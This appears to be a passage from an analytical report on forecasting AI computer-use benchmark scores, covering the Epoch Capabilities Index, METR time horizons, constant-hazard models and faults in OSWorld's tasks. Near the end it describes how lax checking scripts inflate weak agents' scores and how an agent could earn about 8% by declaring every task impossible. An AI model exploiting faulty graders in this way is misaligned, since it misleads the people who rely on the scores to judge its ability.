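The most accurate of the six methods used release date to predict the principal component, then used the principal component to predict the success rate. Its error was about a third lower than when predicting from release date alone. Using an ability score does not always help, since predicting from compute through Elo was the least accurate method. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and because some test windows were only two months long, the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

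Pimpale and colleagues also tested the curve by itself, on all the models rather than only the frontier ones. When they used each model's actual principal component instead of a forecast, the error was 6.8 points. With actual Elo ratings, it was 8.0. Even a perfect forecast of general ability would therefore have left a sizeable error in the predicted benchmark score.

Some of that error may come from the data. In the paper's table, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on hard mathematics problems and Llama 3.1 70B scores 31%, although Qwen has the higher Elo rating. Qwen's low score seems more likely to come from incorrectly formatted answers than from an inability to do mathematics.

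### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to three agent benchmarks. They used Elo ratings because many leading models lacked the scores needed to compute a principal component. For two of the benchmarks, they ran 17 models in a simple harness with a command shell, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. A second set of forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had tuned their harnesses to the test.

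| Benchmark | Kind of work | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, strong harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity problems | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research, expert baseline = 1 | 0.73 | None |

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too low for simple harnesses and too high for strong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 77.2% in the company's own tests with only a shell and a file editor. That was 23 points above the simple-harness forecast, more than three months before the forecast date. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November, six points below the strong-harness forecast.

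The method carried the gap between harnesses forward into its forecasts, but that gap was closing. In the data behind the forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the bugs in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. By late 2025, the models were probably doing much of the planning and checking themselves that a good harness used to add. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecasts might be too conservative because their method did not account for inference compute, which newer models used heavily. The forecasts proved too conservative only for the simple harness.

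Scoring the forecasts for the other two benchmarks fairly would require running models from January 2026 in the same harnesses as the original data. The RE-Bench forecast was in any case very imprecise, with a central date of December 2026 for matching the expert baseline and a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a general ability score that doesn't depend on people's preferences or require every model to take the same tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a combination of 41 benchmarks. It rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, sets out the basic equation:

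score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The paper estimated all three sets of numbers together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

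The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* notes that the scale has no maximum. The set of tests also changes. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the index began including seven new benchmarks in July. Forecasters should save a copy of the scores they use, since later revisions can change a model's past score.

The equation also contains the second forecasting step, because each benchmark's difficulty and steepness define its logistic curve. This is convenient for a new test with few scores. But the paper's method tends to overestimate a benchmark's difficulty when no model does well on it yet and all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Forecasts made at the launch of a test like OSWorld 2.0 would therefore tend to be too low.

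### Whether the line has bent

The forecast of ability assumes that the linear trend will continue. The *Rosetta Stone* paper includes a backtest in which a line fitted to the frontier as of September 2024 slightly underestimated ability over the following year. The researchers chose that date as a hard case because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

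They also looked for a change of pace and found that the annual gain rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. On the index's current scale, Epoch AI estimated the gain at about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after. But the detection method is prone to false alarms, and in simulated data with no acceleration it found one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it judges curves by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. It fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to early data on four measures of ability, then scored their predictions over the next six months. On three measures, including the ECI, a pair of lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well.

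The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts on these problems and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results. Scripts also check most of the work in computer-use benchmarks, so progress on them may have sped up for the same reason, but none of the four measures tests this directly.

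By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier score was rising 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. A least-squares line through its published scores for the seven reasoning-model records up to October 2025 predicts a score of 161.9 for 1 August 2026. The actual record on that day was 162.5, held by Claude Fable 5. Leaving out GPT-5 Pro, the last of the seven records, raises the prediction to 164.1, which is still close. This check slightly overstates the line's accuracy, because Epoch AI used later data to help estimate the early scores.

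Choosing the wrong line causes a much larger error. Extending the slower line for non-reasoning models to August 2025 gives a score of about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. At the newer pace, that gap amounts to ten months of progress.

Progress may have sped up again since. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models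 About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.4 for all developers together.

Epoch AI's public records give a similar figure, but it depends heavily on the end date. The frontier score rose at 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at 18.2 points a year, which is 1.4 times as fast. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5 by 13 August, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 14.4 points a year and the ratio to 1.1.

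How well an index predicts computer use also depends on its mix of tests. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while high-end mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. If he is right, Anthropic's index may be the better guide to computer use, though most of its tests are still well-specified. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up comes largely from AI doing AI research and could compound. If it does, any straight-line forecast would be too low.

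Epoch AI's line predicts a score of 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The interval accounts for scatter around the line and uncertainty in the scores, but not for another change in slope.

### One ability or several

Benchmark scores are closely correlated, which supports the idea of a single factor. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If the benchmarks measured separate skills, the correlation should have been higher within categories. The general score also predicts results outside the index. The *Rosetta Stone* paper found that it explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale),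 compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

However, high correlations are partly due to models improving over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything, so a sample that spans those years will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns of this in its own figures. Forecasters usually care about models released within months of each other, where the shared improvement is much smaller.

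Earlier statistical studies don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023. One found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and the other found only one.

The most relevant evidence for computer use is in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance, well below the 80% in Ruan's older data. A much smaller second component was borderline statistically significant. It had large positive weights on OSWorld, OSUniverse (another computer-use test) and a simulated office job, and large negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, which is why the title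 calls it "Claudiness".

That combination is awkward for a general score. In Burnham's data, computer-use scores moved with scores on agent tasks, while vision scores moved in the opposite direction, even though computer-use agents work from screenshots. The component was already borderline, and it is even less certain because he had to fill in many missing scores from similar models.

Later scores support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher ECI than Claude Opus 4.8 (158.7 against 157.7), but it scored about five points lower on OSWorld-Verified and about eight points lower on OSWorld 2.0. The ECI difference is within the margin of error, and the OSWorld 2.0 difference may be too. Even so, the ECI scores give no reason to expect Claude to lead on these benchmarks.

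Burnham describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that rise together because developers invest in improving all of them at once. He takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Both worlds produce the same benchmark trends while that investment continues, but if developers lost interest in computer use, OSWorld scores would keep rising in a deep world and stall in a contingent one.

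### Both steps on OSWorld-Verified

Suppose a forecaster had fitted the curve at the end of October 2025 to two single models on the official board, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their scores differ by 0.77 in log-odds and their ECIs by 4.6 points, which gives a slope of 0.168 log-odds per ECI point. The table compares the curve's predictions with later results. The predictions use each model's actual ECI, so any error comes from the curve alone.

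| Model | ECI | Curve's prediction | Actual OSWorld-Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | Used in the fit | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | Used in the fit | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 91.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 95.8% | 86.0% |

Every prediction was 8 to 14 points too high. The full two-step forecast for August 2026, which uses the predicted ability of 161.9 instead of the actual one, is 95.5%, or 9.5 points too high. A logistic curve through the same two models' scores, plotted by release date, gives 91.3%. Using general ability made this forecast worse, even though the ability forecast was nearly perfect. Two models are far too few to judge the method, but in this example the weak point was the conversion from ability to score.

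After Claude Sonnet 4.5, each additional ECI point raised the log-odds of success by only about 0.083, half as much as before. Broken tasks may be part of the reason. With a ceiling of 92%, the curve's prediction for Fable 5 falls to 89.7% and its error to under four points. A ceiling reduces the error less for Sonnet 4.6, which was still 20 points below it, but that model scored 78.5% in Anthropic's revised harness, close to the prediction. Progress may also have slowed to a normal pace after mid-2025, when developers were training hard for computer use and it was catching up with other skills. In that case, a curve fitted to the catch-up period would overpredict later scores.

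### When computer use lags behind general ability

The remedy is to forecast the lag separately. The forecaster calculates the score that a model's general ability predicts, subtracts it from the actual score, with both in log-odds, and tracks the difference across releases. If the difference is steady, the forecaster can apply it to later predictions. If it is shrinking, scores will rise faster than general ability alone would predict, and this extra growth should end roughly when the gap closes.

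GPT-5.5, for example, scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, below the roughly 84.5% predicted from its general ability. That prediction starts from Claude Opus 4.8's score and assumes that the log-odds of success rise by 0.083 per ECI point. For a successor two ECI points stronger than GPT-5.5, the forecast is 81% if the lag persists and 87% if it disappears. A forecast should cover both figures, and lean towards the higher one if the developer is visibly investing in computer use.

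Such gaps can close quickly. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Claude Opus 5 by 4.5 points in partial score, but Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, led Opus 5 by 2.4 points. A general rise in ability could explain some of that change.

The frontier score is also hard to forecast because the best model on a test may be specialised, as Holo3 was on OSWorld-Verified in spring 2026. Epoch AI notes that specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field, so a trend fitted to the highest ECI scores can miss them.

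The *Rosetta Stone* paper suggests that when a benchmark departs from the general factor, extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better. OSWorld-Verified is known to depart from that factor and has dozens of dated entries, so its forecast should rely mostly on the direct curve. The general score is more useful for a benchmark with only two or three results, whose history is too short to estimate a slope.

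## Predicting from the length of tasks

Before anyone had run an agent on OSWorld 2.0, a forecaster had no past scores to extrapolate or to use in converting general ability into a success rate. But the benchmark's designers knew how long its workflows take people, a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. If agents' success rates fall predictably as tasks get longer, a forecaster can estimate their scores on the long tasks from their scores on the short ones. The best-developed measure of that relationship is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

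### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

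p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. METR's software tasks have an average β of roughly 0.6, so a task twice as long has 1.82 times the odds of failure. With that slope, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If β were zero, task length would not affect the success rate, and the horizon would be meaningless.

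A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

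To forecast, METR plots the logarithm of the longest horizon so far against release date and draws a straight line:

log2 h = a + x/D

where x is the date in months, a sets the starting level, and D is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale is exponential growth in the horizon itself.

### From seven months to three

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the measurement for 14 models with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A forecaster has to choose among these rates. Over a year, the slowest multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the fastest by 17.

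Some of the acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures, so the exact doubling times may have changed again.

The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice saying, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." If an agent passes almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. METR's current tasks therefore can't confirm forecasts that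 extend the earlier trend to software horizons of several working days.

### Nine benchmarks, from mathematics to driving

Nearly all of those tasks involve software or research, so their trend may not apply to an expenses portal. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for nine benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, web browsing, OSWorld and Tesla's self-driving software.

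METR relied mostly on published scores. Where developers reported results for individual tasks, or for groups of tasks of different difficulty, it estimated h and β together. A single overall score cannot determine both numbers, so for benchmarks with only totals, including OSWorld, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average matched the score.

METR took OSWorld's task lengths from the demonstrations in the original paper and divided them by 0.7236, the human testers' success rate, to include the time spent on failed attempts. At that rate, one success takes an average of 1.38 attempts.

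METR checked the totals-only method on its own software tasks, where it had full data. The horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. The totals-only method did worse on LiveCodeBench, overstating the horizon's growth. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems whose real β is much higher than 0.6. METR had no task-level results for OSWorld, so it couldn't estimate OSWorld's own β. It put task-level data for OSWorld and several other benchmarks at the top of its list of future experiments.

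In software, mathematics and science, leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which put computer use about two years behind. One possible reason is inaccurate clicking, which played a part in more than 75% of the failures examined in the original OSWorld paper. But inaccurate clicking doesn't explain why agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of its pixels.

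Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled only about every 20 months. METR took the average distance that Tesla's system covers before the driver has to take over, as recorded by owners and tracking apps, and converted it into minutes at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, which could bias the data. METR also thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure describes one product more than the whole field. Still, the example is a reason not to apply software's doubling time to other kinds of work, where exponential growth can be several times slower.

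METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it said it couldn't tell whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because OSWorld was almost its only example. Benchmarks may also be a biased sample, since researchers tend to build them for skills that look likely to improve soon.

### Converting OSWorld scores into minutes

This report's conversion, below, is cruder than METR's. It treats every OSWorld task as taking the median time of two minutes, or 2.8 minutes after METR's correction. Solving the logistic formula for the horizon gives h = t · 2^(L/β), where L is the log-odds of the score. The first two scores are those used earlier to fit the OSWorld curve, and the third is Claude Opus 4.8's.

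| Date | Score | Log-odds | Time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.24% | −1.97 | 17 seconds | |
| June 2025 | 42.5% | −0.30 | 2 minutes | 5.0 months |
| June 2026 | 83.5% | 1.62 | 18 minutes | 3.7 months |

The last score comes from the repaired version of the test and the first two from the original, but the repair doesn't explain the short second doubling time. On the official leaderboard for OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, a figure also given in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026). Those two scores alone imply a doubling time of 3.5 months.

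The same conversion partly answers METR's question about whether computer use is catching up with software. Three Claude models have both OSWorld-Verified scores and horizons on METR's original task set. Sonnet 4 had a software horizon of 75 minutes and a converted computer-use horizon of 2.1 minutes, a ratio of 36. The ratio was 24 for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for Opus 4.5. These ratios show no clear trend, so computer use seems to have kept pace with software during 2025 without closing the gap. The evidence is thin because METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is very imprecise.

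These doubling times depend on the assumed slope. A β of 0.8 would lengthen them to 6.7 and 5.0 months, but it would not change a forecast of the OSWorld score, because the forecaster divides by β to get a horizon and then multiplies by β to convert it back to a percentage. If every task has the same length, a horizon that doubles at a steady rate produces a logistic curve in time. The original first doubling time of 5.0 months therefore expresses the same growth rate as the earlier fit's 0.119 log-odds a month. Task length adds nothing to forecasts of the same test, but it is useful for predicting scores on a different test, where β does matter.

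### From two-minute tasks to 96-minute workflows

The median workflow in OSWorld 2.0 takes 96 minutes, which is 34.7 times the corrected OSWorld length, or 5.12 doublings. At 0.6 log-odds per doubling, an agent's log-odds should fall by 3.07 between the two tests. Claude Opus 4.8 has log-odds of 1.62 on the short tasks, so it should have −1.45 on the long ones, a success rate of 19%. Yuan and colleagues measured 20.6% in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

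| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Predicted on OSWorld 2.0 | Measured on OSWorld 2.0 | Task release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 19.0% | 20.6% | June |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 14.6% | 13.0% | June |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | June |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 11.2% | 4.6% | June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 22.2% | 36.1% | August, corrected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 18.9% | 39.6% | August, corrected |

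GPT-5.5's score on the short tasks is OpenAI's own figure, as listed by R&D World. Sonnet 4.6's score comes from the official leaderboard. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%, and using that figure would raise the prediction by only 0.2 points. Kimi K2.6's score also comes from Wizwand.

For the first three models, the predictions are within 2.4 points of the measurements, well inside the margin of error for 108 workflows. That is a good result for a method that uses no scores from the new test. A forecaster in May 2026 who knew the median workflow length could have predicted that agents scoring near 80% on OSWorld would finish between a tenth and a fifth of these workflows.

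The prediction for Opus 4.8 came within 1.6 points of the measured result partly by luck, because other defensible choices would have changed it by much more than that. It would be 28% if β were 0.5, and 12% if β were 0.7. Leaving out METR's correction for human failures, which applies only to the short tasks here, lowers the prediction to 15%. Allowing for a 92% ceiling on OSWorld-Verified raises it to 31%.

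Kimi K2.6 is the first model for which the prediction is clearly wrong. Its short-task score implies about 12 completed workflows, but it completed five. A developer can train a model on short desktop tasks without making it equally good at long ones, and a single β taken from software tasks can't account for that.

The prediction errors for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are larger and in the opposite direction. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have nearly the same score on the short tasks, yet Opus 5 finishes about twice as many of the long workflows. Opus 5 has a horizon of 18 minutes on one test and 59 minutes on the other. A lower ceiling on OSWorld-Verified cannot explain the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, because any ceiling raises both predictions equally.

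Part of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 comes from the repaired workflows that Anthropic used for Opus 5. But Opus 5 already led by 70.6% to 55.7% in partial score before the repairs, according to figures that Steel.dev takes from Anthropic's earlier system card. The repairs added about five points to Opus 5's score, so most of the lead seems to be real.

OSWorld-Verified had probably stopped measuring some kinds of improvement. At scores near the top, the remaining failures may be due more to faulty tasks and odd requests than to an agent's lack of ability. Yuan and colleagues also found that agents failed the long workflows mostly by dropping constraints, missing new information and skipping final checks, and that less than 7% of the agents' effort went into recovering from and repairing mistakes. A model that gets better at these things can finish many more long workflows while improving almost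 not at all on two-minute tasks.

### Success rates by workflow length

The overall scores can match even if the curve has the wrong shape. To see how success varies with length, Yuan and colleagues had two annotators give a time range for each workflow, such as 10 to 30 minutes. They combined the midpoints of the two ranges and sorted the workflows into five groups.

The predictions for GPT-5.5 in the table below use its OSWorld-Verified horizon of 12.5 minutes, the midpoint of each group, and a β of 0.6.

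| Human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5, predicted | GPT-5.5, measured | Claude Opus 4.7, measured | Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 38% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 13% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 10% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

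The two stronger models finished 20 to 24% of the shortest workflows, fewer than predicted, and none of those longer than 163 minutes. Their success rates barely changed from the first group to the third, with GPT-5.5's log-odds of success falling by only about 0.2 per doubling of length, a third of the assumed slope. METR considers the link between length and success too weak for a meaningful horizon when most models have a β below 0.25. Between the third group and the fourth, success dropped sharply even though the workflows were only slightly longer, so no single β describes both the slow decline and the sharp drop.

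With about 20 workflows in each group, some of this could be noise. The curve predicts one success for GPT-5.5 among the 17 longest workflows, and if the curve is right, the chance of no successes is about 31%. The shortfall on the shortest workflows, six successes where the curve predicts nine or ten, isn't decisive either. The other models also finished none of the longest workflows, but they attempted the same 17, so a few faulty or unusually difficult workflows would lower all the models' success rates.

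The table also shows that treating every workflow as 96 minutes long lowers GPT-5.5's predicted score. The median alone gives 14.6%, while averaging the five predictions gives 18%, which is further from the measured 13.0%. A more careful conversion would use the full range of lengths on both tests, as METR does.

### When agents will finish half the workflows

An agent should finish half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows when its horizon reaches their median length of 96 minutes. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of 18 minutes in June 2026, so horizons have to double 2.4 times from there. That would take nine months at 3.7 months per doubling and twelve months at 5.0, which implies 50% binary completion between about March and June 2027.

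The doubling times METR measured on software would widen this range. The doubling time since 2024 gives January 2027, the one since 2023 gives spring 2027, and the seven-month doubling time for the whole period gives autumn 2027.

Scores since June have exceeded the projection. It implied 25 to 28% for September, when Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though on repaired tasks. It implied 27 to 31% for October, when *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 35.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the official August release. The paper's interface lets the model use screenshots, code and a structured text description of an application's buttons and fields, originally provided for screen readers. The same model scored 31.4% on the official leaderboard, so the new interface raised its score by almost four points.

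Wang and colleagues also give binary scores for GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI published only partial scores. The model finished 32.4% of the workflows with Wang and colleagues' interface and 31.5% with an existing one, both slightly above the October projection. Outside the frontier, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported in August that Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, scored 21.2%, about the same as the best score two months earlier.

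How far the date should move depends on which of these scores is the better starting point. The same two doubling times lead to 50% in November or December 2026 if we start from Fable 5.1's 41.7% in September, and in February or March 2027 if we start from the 35.2% in October. The top binary score on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard was still 44.3% on 5 December, but some models are missing from that board, so an agent may already have passed 50%. A date between December 2026 and March 2027 now looks more likely than the original window.

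The results by length are a reason not to move the date earlier. Half the benchmark is 54 workflows. If agents kept failing all 17 of the longest, they would need to complete 59% of the rest. If they also kept failing the workflows of 137 to 163 minutes, they would need to complete 77% of the remaining 70. Agents therefore have to improve on workflows of more than two hours, almost none of which the June models completed, or become very reliable on the shorter ones.

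### Is length a good measure of difficulty?

One objection to the exponential trend is that it comes from the formula that converts scores into horizons, and for the OSWorld conversion this is correct. The formula makes the logarithm of the horizon a linear function of the score's log-odds, so if the log-odds rise in a straight line over time, the horizon must grow exponentially. The OSWorld horizons therefore restate a logistic curve in minutes and are not separate evidence of exponential progress.

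METR's own horizons are less open to this criticism. METR has results for individual tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, so for most models it can estimate the 50% point from tasks of about that length. Nguyen and Fithian also stressed that its calculation does not assume exponential growth. The OSWorld figures rely much more on the assumed curve. Opus 4.8's horizon of 18 minutes is more than six times the length of the typical task in the test, and METR warns of large errors when an estimate based only on total scores is far from the median task length.

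A second objection is that longer tasks aren't always harder. METR found several examples in its cross-domain study. On one video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what it can do. METR suspects that questions about long videos need no more reasoning steps than questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, a plausible proxy for its length, had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

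Computer use gives some support to both sides. METR would expect length to matter in OSWorld 2.0 workflows because their steps are linked, and agents did fail the longest ones. But an agent that can write code can do a task differently from a person with a mouse. GPT-5.5 reached the required score in Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the screen and pressed the keys, so the time a person needs to play well has little bearing on how hard the task was for the agent. Yuan and colleagues also found that agents often failed tasks that people consider easy. Human time remains useful mainly because designers can measure it before any agent has taken the test.

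The third objection accepts that length matters but disputes the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if an agent has to get through a series of steps, and each minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, success should decline exponentially with length:

p = 2^(−t/h)

In this constant-hazard model, the horizon h works like a half-life. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, compared with 35% and 23% under the logistic curve with a β of 0.6. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve. The same agent would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks under the constant-hazard model, but would reach 80% only on 12-minute tasks under the logistic curve.

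METR acknowledges that success may be multiplicative in this way when length strongly predicts difficulty. METR itself used a constant failure rate for Tesla, multiplying the average time between interventions by the natural logarithm of 2 to get the time at which the chance of success is 50%.

The constant-hazard model predicts poorly from one OSWorld test to the other. Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% success rate on 2.8-minute tasks implies a half-life of about 10.6 minutes, so it should finish 0.2% of 96-minute workflows, which is less than one of the 108. It finished about a fifth. The model also doesn't fit the results within OSWorld 2.0. If GPT-5.5 completes 24% of workflows at around 22 minutes, it should complete about 1% at three times that length, but it completed 19%.

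Ord's reasoning could still hold for each task separately, if each has its own constant hazard, low for some and high for others. Agents would fail the high-hazard tasks almost immediately but keep completing low-hazard ones at lengths where the average hazard would have ended nearly every run. The combined success rate would then fall much more slowly than any single exponential. Such a mixture would produce results like those of GPT-5, which always passed a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed another third. Two tests with the same median task length can therefore give quite different scores, depending on how many of their tasks are easy for agents.

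## When the test itself changes

Some of the rise in OSWorld scores could come from a reworded instruction, a repaired checking script or a website that started working again, rather than from better agents. The forecasts so far have assumed that each benchmark stays fixed, so they would attribute a rise in the best score from 60% to 80% entirely to better agents. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld when the best scores were near 70%. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks, a second rechecked a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

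### Faults in OSWorld's tasks

According to the review, the July 2025 update changed most of the task instructions, and XLANG Lab had since changed about another 10% without renaming the test. Fixing impossible tasks can raise the scores of agents tested afterwards. If a repair made 10% of the tasks fair, an agent that can do 60% of fair tasks would gain six percentage points without improving, and a trend line spanning the repair would show that gain as progress.

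About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and changes to those sites push scores down instead. One task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and its script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site makes the task impossible to pass. If a third of the live-web tasks broke this way over a year, an agent that had passed 85% of them would lose almost three percentage points from its overall score. If scores were otherwise rising, that loss would look like slower progress, and repairing the tasks would then look like a sudden improvement in the agent.

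Another 10% or so of the tasks have serious errors. Some scripts are too strict. In one task, the user wants a rental car in Boston from the 10th to the 11th, but the script also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the user never mentioned. Other scripts are too lax. When a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, the script accepts any reduction in zoom, even to an unreadable 10%. Lax scripts raise the scores of weak agents most, because strong agents would have passed anyway.

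XLANG Lab deliberately made about 8% of the tasks impossible, and the correct response to those is to say so. An agent with no computer skills could therefore score about 8% by declaring every task impossible. That is two-thirds of the 12.24% that the best model scored at launch, though nothing suggests that the model earned its points this way.

The review also found that agents can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and Python scripts. Filling the blank cells of a spreadsheet, for example, takes a few lines of code. Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded software packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness gave it no tool for running code. An agent that completed all of these tasks and half of the others would score 72.5%, the same as the human testers. These scores are legitimate, since the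 user gets the right spreadsheet either way. But part of the rise in scores reflects progress in coding, so extrapolating it to jobs that can only be done by pointing and clicking would probably overestimate how often agents succeed.

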